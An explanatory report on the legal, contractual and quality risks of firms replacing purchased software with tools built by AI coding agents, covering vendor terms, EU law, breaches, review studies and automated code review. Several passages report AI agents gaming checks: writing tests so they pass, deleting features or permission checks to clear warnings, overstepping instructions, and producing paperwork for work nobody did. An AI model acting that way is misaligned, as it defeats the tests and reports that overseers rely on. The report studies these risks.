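| Security | Must maintain "appropriate" safeguards and not materially weaken them during the subscription | No promise that the code is secure | Whatever the firm arranges |
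| Outside audits | Must keep up the ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports it holds for a service | Audits of Anthropic's own business, not of the customer's tool | None unless the firm commissions them |
| Notice of a breach | "Without undue delay" after learning of it | None for a tool that Anthropic does not run | The firm has to notice the breach itself |
| Faulty work | The customer can leave if the vendor does not put a serious breach right, and get back fees paid in advance | The code comes "as is" | The firm repairs it at its own cost |
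| Indemnity | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims only, with exceptions | None |
| Most the customer can recover | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, apart from the indemnity | Nothing |
| Losses excluded | Lost profits, business interruption and other indirect losses | Lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses | The firm bears them all |

The vendor's security promises are binding, but it is hard for a customer to recover money when the vendor breaks them. Salesforce warrants that it won't weaken its security during a subscription. If it did, the customer's only remedy under that warranty would be to end the contract and get a refund for the unused months. A customer could also claim damages for a failure to maintain proper safeguards, but only up to the contract's liability cap. It might then have to argue that the cost of notifying everyone affected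 is a direct loss, because it can't recover indirect losses.

Neither indemnity would help if employees sued over leaked bank details, because both cover other kinds of claims, such as copyright infringement. Anthropic's also does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from changes the customer made to the code, or from combining the code with technology Anthropic did not supply. An expense tool built on public libraries and a hosted database is such a combination.

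Anthropic's terms also make the customer responsible for evaluating the agent's output before using it and deciding where a human should review it. The analyst who built the expense tool accepted that duty but could not carry it out. The terms do not distinguish between a missing check and an agent that oversteps its instructions. If an agent deleted a year of claims, the customer would face the same cap and the same exclusion for lost data.

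If the analyst built the tool on a personal subscription, the company may not be a party to the contract and would have trouble relying on any promise in the business terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) form a contract between Anthropic and the individual user. Individual plans have separate terms, which also cover Claude Code used through those plans, according to Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*.

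Two clauses in Salesforce's agreement matter to firms considering building their own software. One bars customers from accessing a service to build a product with similar features or graphics, except where the law allows it. An analyst who gives an agent a login to the old product and asks for "the same thing" could therefore breach the agreement. The other clause requires a customer that connects a tool to Salesforce, such as a new front end, to defend Salesforce against third-party claims arising from that tool, unless Salesforce's own breach caused them.

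### Whether buying software transfers the risk

An article in the business school INSEAD's publication, INSEAD Knowledge, argues that a firm buying specialised software also buys compliance with security frameworks, ISO certifications and "GDPR indemnity" (protection against claims under the EU's data protection law). A firm that builds its own has "no vendor to sue, no platform to blame and no security patch to purchase". The article adds that the cost of certifying the software and insuring against claims would quickly use up the firm's savings.

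Salesforce's terms include the certifications and patches but not the GDPR indemnity. Data protection claims fall under the same liability cap as everything else, and that cap covers the customer and all its affiliates together.

Invented but plausible figures can illustrate how much the right to sue is worth. Suppose the 300-person company used to pay €8 per employee per month for its expense product, or €28,800 a year, under a contract with a cap like Salesforce's. It now pays €1,200 a year for a coding agent. A leak costs it €150,000 in investigation, legal advice and compensation.

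| | Most the company can recover | Least it bears itself |
|---|---|---|
| Bought product | €28,800 (19.2%) | €121,200 |
| Agent-built tool | €1,200 (0.8%) | €148,800 |

The company would bear most of the loss in either case. By cancelling, it gave up at most €27,600 of possible recovery, the same amount it saves on fees in one year. If the chance of such a leak were one in fifty a year, the right to recover €28,800 would be worth at most €576 a year, which is a weak reason to keep a subscription.

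Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap on the vendor's liability for data breaches, though a company of 300 has less bargaining power. A vendor that handles personal data for its customers also has duties under the GDPR. Regulators can fine it, and people whose data it failed to protect can sue it directly, so its contract with the customer does not cap all of its liability. The vendor therefore has reasons to prevent leaks that Anthropic does not have for the analyst's tool.

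INSEAD Knowledge is right that the firm loses something important, but most of what it loses is the vendor's work rather than the chance to claim money from the vendor. The firm would replace more of this by spending part of its €27,600 saving on a penetration test and some hours of a professional's time than by looking for another company to sue.

In *When the Vibes Are Off*, Kemper (2025) also doubts that liability will make software safer. Many software companies limit their warranties, and customers can't fully judge a product's security before they buy it. Kemper still thinks the threat of damages may discourage people from selling vibe-coded products without checking them carefully. That incentive is missing for an in-house tool because its developer and customer are the same firm.

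### One vendor's breach and hundreds of customers

Sharing a vendor with many other firms also has risks, as customers of the sales software company Salesloft learned in August 2025. Salesloft owned Drift, an AI chat agent that many firms used on their websites. When customers connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, it held tokens, which are digital keys that let one program into another without a password.

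Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

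Customers also learned of the danger slowly. On 20 August Salesloft announced a security issue and asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but did not say that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). The thieves also had tokens for other services, including Slack and Microsoft Azure. On 28 August Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as potentially compromised. A customer that relied on Salesloft's first notice could have left other systems open for those eight days.

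Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform. Under Salesforce's current terms, the company isn't responsible for data lost through another supplier's application, even one listed in its own marketplace. A customer who lost data this way would have to pursue the smaller supplier, as would hundreds of others whose claims arose in the same ten days. If the supplier couldn't pay them all, the customer could recover less than even a liability cap of one year's fees would allow.

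A firm with its own chat tool would have avoided this breach but would not necessarily have been safer, because an in-house tool that connects to Salesforce also needs a token that someone has to protect. The WorkOS breach exposed customer records through such a tool.

### EU product rules and software for a firm's own use

The EU has two new laws on the safety of products that include software, and they treat in-house tools differently.

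The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It requires manufacturers to assess risks, design products securely and repair vulnerabilities. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm CMS.

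The Act applies only to products placed on the market. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that a product a firm makes for its own use doesn't count as placed on the market, and give the example of development tools that a manufacturer builds for itself. The analyst's expense tool is therefore outside the Act. The FAQs are the work of Commission staff and do not bind courts, but on this point they follow the Commission's general guide to EU product rules.

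Much of the software that firms replace also falls outside the Act. According to the same answers, standalone SaaS is not a product with digital elements. The exception is an online service that a product's manufacturer designs and that the product needs to work. If the old expense vendor supplied a phone app for photographing receipts, the app would probably count as a product, and the Act would also cover the servers behind it. A company that cancels a purely browser-based service loses no protection under this law.

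A company that sells the expense tool to another business, or supplies it free as part of its commercial activity, may, however, become a manufacturer with all of the Act's duties. An analyst could trigger these duties by emailing the tool to a client.

#### The new Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless. According to Inside Privacy, the new version extends this to software and AI and lets people claim for more kinds of damage, including psychological harm. The law firm Reed Smith says the new version applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a correction to the original date.

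Under the directive, a product is "put into service" when it is first used in the course of business without having been placed on the market before. A person or company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive can therefore apply to a tool that never leaves the firm.

The directive would still do little for the victims of an expense-tool leak. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* presents the rules as a way for consumers to claim compensation. The directive covers any natural person, which includes employees but not companies, so the firm could not use it to recover its own losses. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional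 purposes. A loss of privacy or money alone is not enough, so an employee whose bank details leaked would normally have to rely on data protection law.

The directive matters more for in-house tools that affect physical safety. Suppose a firm's agent-built maintenance tool drops a lift inspection from the schedule, and a visitor is hurt when the lift fails. The visitor might be able to claim against the firm as the manufacturer of defective software, without proving that anyone was negligent. According to the Commission's answers, a manufacturer is also liable for defects caused by an update or by its failure to supply one. A firm whose agent changes the tool every week has many opportunities to introduce a defect.

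An EU directive takes effect through national laws. In September 2026, only three of the 27 member states had finished writing the new rules into their law and 12 more had drafts, according to Drug & Device Law (2026), a blog by product liability lawyers. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company, so the visitor's rights could depend on which country the lift is in.

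The EU has no separate law on who is liable when an AI system causes harm. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring back plans for one. According to Kemper, the United States has no general law on the security of software products and relies on rules for particular sectors, contracts and ordinary liability claims.

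### Duties that stay with the firm

Other laws regulate what a firm does with data and money, whoever wrote its software.

#### Data protection

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. When the company rented the old product, it was the controller of the data in its employees' expense claims, and the vendor was a processor, which handles data on a controller's instructions. When the company cancelled the product, it kept its duties as controller and took over the vendor's practical work.

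Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. Under Article 33, a controller must tell the data protection authority about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a 96-hour deadline and fewer compulsory reports, so the rules now in force may differ from these.

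Article 82 gives people a right to compensation, and two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice make it harder for a firm to blame its software or its staff. In a December 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the court held that the controller must prove its security measures were appropriate. In April 2024, in a case against the German company juris, it held that a controller can't escape liability just by showing that someone acting under its authority made the mistake. The company therefore could not defend itself by blaming the analyst, and blaming the agent that wrote the software seems an even weaker defence.

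The company needs evidence that its security was appropriate, such as a risk assessment, test results and a record of who approved the tool. The analyst could ask the agent to write all of this in a few minutes. Kemper calls the result "vibe compliance", plausible paperwork describing work that nobody did. Such paperwork could make the company's position worse, because it would show that somebody knew which checks were necessary.

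#### Financial firms in the EU

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies in the EU since January 2025. It makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for the risks of its computer systems. A firm that buys technology from a supplier remains fully responsible for complying with the law.

The detailed rules under DORA require financial firms to test and approve systems before use, with more testing for more critical systems. The requirements also apply, in proportion to the risk, to systems that users outside the IT department develop or manage, which makes them unusually relevant to vibe coding. If the analyst worked at a bank, the rules would cover the expense tool even though no programmer was involved. The bank could hardly have tested or approved the tool if it didn't know the tool existed.

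DORA also requires firms to send their regulator a first report of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Few analysts could investigate a tool in that time if they can't read its code.

#### Financial reporting in the United States

Companies with shares listed in the United States must keep internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management must assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the company's reports. At larger listed companies, an outside auditor examines these controls too.

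An expense tool that lets staff approve their own claims has the kind of fault these controls are meant to prevent. Expense claims at a 300-person company may be too small for the fault to matter to the accounts, but the refund and budget-approval tools that some firms now build could handle much larger sums.

When a company buys software, it can often give its auditors a SOC 1 report from the supplier, which covers the supplier's controls that affect its customers' financial statements. When it builds its own tool, it has to show the auditors who can change the code and who approved each change. An analyst who can change the approval rules through an agent and also submit claims under them has a conflict that auditors look for, even if the analyst is honest. These rules mostly don't apply to private companies, but their banks or investors may ask for similar controls.

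### What insurance may cover

Cyber insurance can cover some of the costs that contracts leave with the firm, typically those of the investigation, notices to the people affected and some legal claims. Insurers are still working out how to treat AI, and their approaches differ. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. These exclusions are not for cyber policies. In 2024 Coalition, a cyber insurer, added wording that expressly covers security failures caused by AI.

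A more immediate danger for the company with the expense tool is an inaccurate insurance application. Insurers ask about protections such as backups and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy, arguing that the manufacturer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides later agreed to cancel it. If a company states that all its systems require this protection, without knowing about the analyst's tool, its insurer could make a similar argument.

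The company should tell its insurer about tools that hold personal data or move money, and ask in writing whether the policy covers software its own staff built with AI.

### One leak from the expense tool

Suppose the company is in the EU. Because the expense tool lacks access checks, an attacker with a warehouse worker's password copies the names, bank details and receipts of all 300 employees. Some receipts are from clinics and pharmacies.

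With the old product, the vendor's staff might have noticed the copying, and the contract would have required them to tell the company without undue delay. Now the company has to discover the leak itself. Slow detection gives the attacker more time and may be evidence that the company's security was inadequate. It doesn't automatically make the company miss the 72-hour deadline for telling the authority, because that period starts only when the company becomes aware of the breach.

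The company then has to notify the authority. It probably has to notify its employees too, because bank details and health information together create a high risk. The report to the authority should describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the company's response. Without a reliable log, the company may have to assume that the attacker took everything. The AI provider has no role in these notices if the data leaked from the tool rather than the provider's own systems.

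The company pays for the investigation, the repair and any compensation its employees win. The authority can also fine it for inadequate security, up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company of this size would normally face a much smaller fine, since fines have to be proportionate. Many countries restrict insurance for fines, but the company's insurer may cover part of the other costs, subject to the policy's conditions.

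The company has few parties to pursue. The attacker is legally responsible but may be impossible to find. A claim against the AI provider would have to overcome the "as is" clause and the company's own duty to evaluate the code, and would recover at most €1,200 under the figures above. Anthropic requires customers in the European Economic Area to arbitrate in Dublin, which could easily cost more than that. The company could claim against the database host if the hosting were at fault, but here the fault was in the tool. Employment law in many European countries limits what the company can recover from the analyst.

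If the same leak had come from the old product because the vendor had left out a check, the company would still have had to notify the authority and its employees. The vendor would have owed the company up to €28,800, repaired the fault for every customer and answered to the regulator for its own part in the leak.

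## Studies of human review and understanding

Anthropic's terms leave the customer to decide where a person should review an agent's code, and the GDPR requires a company to prove that its security was appropriate. Both duties are easier to meet if somebody has time to read the code and can understand it. Studies of people who program with AI suggest that as agents write more of the code, people have less time to read it and understand less of it.

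### A firm that ordered twice the output

The best evidence about time comes from a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It used the records of 196,212 pull requests and the usage logs of two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. The company, which the paper doesn't name, put no limit on its staff's use of these tools.

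Output doubled in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The company also had more active developers by then, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review within months of the order.

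The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near half. Combining these shares with the growth in volume shows roughly what happened to each 100 pull requests' worth of work.

| What human reviewers did | Of every 100 pull requests before | Of the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
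| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number they approved without comment or never reviewed rose about fourfold, from 61 to 245.

The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month. If people were reading just as carefully, the additional changes should have produced more comments, unless the code had improved or the automated reviewer had already raised the obvious points. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a careful reviewer may have nothing to add.

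Reviewers seem to have checked AI-written code at least as closely as other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those that the company had labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing.

#### Why reverts stayed flat

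A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the period, and it didn't rise when individual developers started using AI. In the week after merging their own AI-labelled pull request, developers were more likely to open a bug fix, but they were also more likely, by about the same margin, to open a new feature, so their activity increased in general and not especially on repairs.

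One explanation is that quality did not drop, perhaps because the automated reviewers caught as many faults as the people they replaced, or because those people never caught many.

The other explanation is that more faults went unnoticed, since developers can only revert a faulty change if someone notices the fault. If 40 of 1,000 changes are faulty and a team notices and reverts half of those 40, its revert rate is 2%. If faulty changes double to 80 and the team notices only a quarter of them, the rate is still 2%, but unnoticed faults rise from 20 to 60.

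At the level of AI use in April 2026, AI raised the number of bug fixes per developer by an estimated factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones. He and colleagues couldn't determine which from the company's records because they had no access to the issue tracker. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems right.

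A missing access check, for example, would seldom lead to a revert, because nothing visibly breaks.

#### What the lack of randomisation leaves open

Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the early adopters were far more productive than their colleagues even before they started. He et al. therefore compared each developer with their own earlier months, and with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same month. On this comparison, AI raised a developer's output about 1.5 times at the April 2026 level of use.

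The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at about the same time in early 2026, so the data can't show how much of it was due to AI. Even the 1.5 is uncertain, because the data can't separate the effect of AI from that of a developer's decision to work differently, if both began in the same month. Stricter statistical methods also give smaller effects.

The review findings have no comparison group because the whole company adopted automated review at once. They cover only one firm, which doubled its output. A firm with as much AI-written code but a different policy might have kept more of its human review.

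In public projects, by contrast, human review of agents' code seems to have become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests on GitHub that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for people's own pull requests. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who looked at them was the developer who had set the agent to work. Whether agents' code now gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

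### The arithmetic of a review queue

Ten reviewers who each spend five hours a week on review have 50 hours a week in total. If their colleagues submit 100 changes a week, the reviewers can spend 30 minutes on each. If agents raise the number to 200, they can spend only 15. If they keep spending 30 minutes on each change, they will finish 100 a week and the backlog will grow by 100 a week. After ten weeks, 1,000 changes will be waiting, and a new change will have ten weeks of review work ahead of it.

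A firm can also spend more hours on review or review fewer changes. To keep up at 30 minutes per change, each of the ten reviewers would need ten hours of a 40-hour week, or a quarter of their time.

The company in He and colleagues' study had 1.5 times as many reviewers for 3.1 times as many changes, and the share of changes without human review rose from 11% to 32%. Suppose it started with 10 reviewers, who had five hours each and 100 changes to cover between them. They would have had about 34 minutes for each change they reviewed. After the increase, 15 reviewers would have 75 hours for 310 changes, which is about 21 minutes for each change they reviewed, or 14 minutes if they reviewed them all. The five hours are invented, so these times only illustrate the size of the reduction.

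The real company also had a queue. In late 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. This figure then fell, mostly because more changes skipped the queue. For changes that a person commented on, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge.

Requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes, as Amazon denies having done, lengthens the review queue unless those engineers also get more time. Automated reviewers add capacity, but how much depends on how many faults they find.

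The 300-person company would run out of time much sooner. Suppose it has one programmer who can spare five hours a week for review, and its staff have built 20 tools that each change once a week. The programmer then has 15 minutes for each change. The median change in the study was 61 lines. If the programmer reads that many lines in 15 minutes, reading a program of the median length in the audit by Deng and colleagues would take about 34 hours, or almost seven weeks of review time. Nobody would review the other 19 tools during those weeks.

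### What programmers learn when AI helps

More time helps only if the reviewer understands the code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers who use AI come to understand the code they have just written. They did the work at Anthropic, which does not obviously benefit from the result.

Researchers gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

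The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more practice finding errors. The median participant in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

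Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
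| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI. The groups were tiny and participants chose their own approach, so this result doesn't show that asking questions protects understanding. Someone who is curious about how code works may both ask more questions and remember more of the answers.

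The experiment also differs from work with a current agent because the assistant was a chat window running the old GPT-4o. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would know after a year of using the library at work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect because agents need even less from the user. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

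In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. A firm that tells its staff to check an agent's code by hand should expect some of them to ask an AI to do it.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. Participants who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and their results with AI overstated how well they could do alone. A manager who judges employees by their AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate their ability to repair a tool when the agent fails. However, participants chose whether to ask for help, so weaker puzzle-solvers may simply have asked more often.

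These are all short experiments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that the current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale, because controlled studies are small and the data AI companies collect on real use show what people produce with AI, not what they learn.

### Building software without opening a file

Unlike the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people in *Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) could avoid dealing with code altogether. The researchers studied 20 YouTube videos about vibe coding. Seven showed people at work, for about 16 hours and 254 prompts in total, and in the other 13 people talked about their experiences.

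Four of the seven people at work read at least some of the code. The other three, including one professional programmer, never read any of it.

The case closest to the analyst's is that of a person without formal programming training who spent almost five hours building a web application without opening a file. When something failed, they pasted the error message back to the agent, and they once sent 31 prompts in a row, over about an hour, that contained only error messages. They asked the AI where their administration page was and whether a particular error was important enough to fix. They also turned on a mode that let the agent run commands on their computer without asking permission.

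They were aware of this, and said on camera how frustrating it was to "assume the AI knows what it's doing". But everything they knew about the software came from what they saw on screen or from the agent that wrote it.

By contrast, when the agent in another video reported that all its tests had passed, a professional programmer suspected that it had written the tests so that they would pass. The programmer checked what the program was doing and found a bug.

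Chou and colleagues picked the videos to cover many kinds of people, so "three out of seven" can't be used to estimate how common it is to skip reading the code. People who stream to an audience may also exaggerate. One said they would "accept all without even reading" because that was the spirit of vibe coding. The same person might be more careful with a company's payments. The videos are mainly useful for showing in detail what supervising an agent is like for someone who depends on it for every answer.

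### Dependence on one employee

If the analyst is the only person who knows the expense tool, nobody at the company will understand it after the analyst leaves. The Next Web's *Is the ‘SaaSpocalypse’ a myth?* argues that firms that build their own software think they are escaping dependence on a vendor, when "they are replacing it with reliance on individuals", which it calls "usually a worse trade". A vendor has several people who know the product, while a single employee can resign, fall ill or move to another department.

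Many programmers share this worry. Agarwal and colleagues used AI models to sort the arguments in 3,100 articles and online discussions about code review. Some of the writers warn of "comprehension debt", meaning that a team's understanding falls further behind its code with every change that nobody reads properly. Others say that nobody can explain why an agent wrote code a certain way, because no person made the decision. They also mention the "bus factor", the number of people a project could lose before nobody left understood it. These are opinions, some of them from companies that sell review tools, so they are good evidence of what practitioners fear but don't show how often it happens.

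The usual reply is that the agent can explain the code to the analyst's successor or write it again. In a blog post, *Why I Love “Vibe Coding”*, the AI consultancy Tribe AI asks whether messy AI-written code matters if a firm can "brute force fix it with AI". *Echoes of AI* (2025) offers some support for this. It reports a randomised trial of how easily developers could work on code that others had written with AI help. According to He and colleagues, the trial found that the AI-assisted code was no harder to maintain. But developers had written that code using AI as an assistant, so the trial doesn't cover tools whose code nobody had read.

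The reply is also stronger for this tool than for older software. When a programmer leaves, the company loses their knowledge of the code. The analyst never had that knowledge, and an agent can read the code for a successor as well as it did for the analyst.

The analyst knows why the tool works as it does. Suppose the tool lets the sales department claim up to £2,000 without a second signature, while everyone else needs one above £1,000. An agent can find this in the code and describe it accurately, but it can't tell from the code whether the finance director agreed to an exception or the first agent made a mistake. Rewriting the tool doesn't help, because the new agent will either copy the exception or drop it, and the analyst's successor won't know which is right.

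The claim "usually a worse trade" therefore seems too strong, and The Next Web gives no data for it. Dependence on the analyst is easier to reduce than dependence on a vendor. The analyst can write down each rule and who approved it, and a second person can hold the passwords. The company can then ask a colleague to make a small change with the agent while the analyst is on holiday, to find any problems before the analyst leaves for good.

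### The precedent of spreadsheets

Staff built their own business software in spreadsheets long before coding agents existed, often without the IT department's involvement. Researchers have measured how often these spreadsheets contain errors.

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) compiles inspections of 85 spreadsheets in real use. Most inspections took several days, and inspectors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. Commercial auditing firms did most of the inspections, and companies probably send them the spreadsheets that matter most or already look doubtful, so the error rate for all spreadsheets could be lower.

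In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone made errors in 3.9% of spreadsheet cells. Large collections of professional code inspections found errors at a similar rate, in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines, so this isn't a sign of unusual carelessness. But a total often depends on many cells, and the chance of an error grows with each one, as it does with each file in an application. By the same simple calculation, a result that depends on 25 cells has a 63% chance of containing an error, and one that depends on 100 cells has a 98% chance.

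Even small spreadsheets often contain errors. *What We Know; What We Think* (2008) reports that 51% of the spreadsheets in a set of experiments had errors, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* questions whether such results apply to offices, because nobody had observed people building spreadsheets at work closely enough to see them make mistakes.

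A single spreadsheet error can be expensive even when the spreadsheet has no security fault and nobody attacks it. A list of spreadsheet failures in Science News includes a cut-and-paste error that changed the ranking of bids and led to contracts at higher prices than warranted. This matches the case of TransAlta, a Canadian power company that lost $24 million in 2003 after such an error in its bids for electricity transmission contracts.

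#### What firms did about the errors

Many firms barely used controls on spreadsheets, so it is hard to say what those controls achieved. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2015) quotes Panko as writing that organisations "do not regularly implement even fairly simple controls". One corporate officer accepted the error rates but thought a full inspection of every spreadsheet was impractical. The volume of work to review was therefore already a problem decades before AI agents added to it.

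In nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, people looking for errors in a spreadsheet found 60% on average. In one study of experienced spreadsheet developers, fewer than one in ten spotted three of the 14 errors, and nobody found all 14. In another, experience made inspectors faster but no more thorough. A single reviewer of program code finds only 20% to 40% of the errors, which is why formal code inspections use teams.

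Adding a second reviewer may not be enough. The Society of Actuaries (2008) reports that in Panko's research, working in pairs produced no statistically significant increase in errors detected, while working in groups of four raised the detection rate by two-thirds. Four people also use four times as many hours as one, so a firm could do this for only a few tools.

Panko adds that errors of omission are especially hard to detect. An absent access check is one such error, so a reviewer could read every line of the expense tool and still not notice that the check is missing.

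Firms kept using spreadsheets despite these errors. Perhaps most of the errors cost little, or perhaps nobody noticed the expensive ones. The flat revert rate for AI-written code could have the same two explanations. The comparison is limited, though, because a spreadsheet error usually produces a wrong number, which a person can question before acting on it, while the expense tool sends payment instructions to a bank. A finance analyst who doubts a spreadsheet total can also click on the cell and read the formula, but can't read the code that does the same calculation in the expense tool.

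## Automated review, proofs and review matched to risk

People who inspect spreadsheets find about 60% of the errors, and a busy reviewer may approve an agent's code without reading it. There is also more code to review each year. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* cites NCSC research that defects per line of code have stayed roughly constant while the source code in systems doubles every 42 months on average. On those figures, the number of defects doubles too. A firm that can't hire more reviewers can automate some of the review and reserve its reviewers for the tools that could do the most damage.

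### A pipeline that checks and repairs code

Static analysis takes the least effort, because a scanner can check every change automatically. In the expense tool, it could trace text from the "purpose of trip" box into a database command and warn that the code doesn't make the text safe first. But it can't check whether the tool follows the company's own approval rules.

An AI reviewer can compare the code with a description of what it should do, so it is more likely to notice a missing rule. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that combines AI review with scanners. An AI model writes a short Python program. Two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, search it for known fault patterns while a second copy of the same model reviews it. The pipeline adds background to the reviewer's findings, such as how attackers use each weakness and how to avoid it in Python.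 The model that wrote the program then repairs it, and the scanners run again.

Surikov tried this with four Claude models on 26 tasks chosen because they tend to produce nine common types of weakness. In one set-up the writer received only the AI reviewer's findings, and in the other it also received the scanners'. Each model did every task ten times in each set-up. The table gives the average number of scanner findings per program.

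| Model | First draft | Repaired after AI review | Repaired after AI review and scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| All four | 1.34 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

AI review alone reduced the findings by 42%, and adding the scans brought the reduction to 57%. The extra gain comes partly from the test's design, because the scanners then both supplied the list of faults and counted those that remained. The result shows that a model can clear a scanner's warnings, but not that the program is safe. Surikov points out that the scanners miss logic errors, authentication flaws and faults that appear only when the program runs. Many of the problems that the audit of 200 applications found most often are of these kinds.

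Depending on the model and set-up, 15% to 22% of the repairs also introduced at least one type of finding that was not there before. With the scans included, the 1,040 repairs introduced 278 new findings, or 0.27 per program. The average program ended with 0.58 findings, so nearly half of them seem to have come from the repairs themselves. A firm that lets an agent fix its own code should scan it again afterwards and check that the program still works, because a model can get rid of a warning by deleting the feature that caused it. Surikov did not check whether the repaired programs still worked.

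### Detection rates and false alarms

AI reviewers have become much better at finding faults. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the share of vulnerabilities language models found on CyberGym, an academic test, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the 493 issues, found across 25 projects, included silently disabled protections. An agent creates the same sort of fault when it removes a permission check to get rid of an error message.

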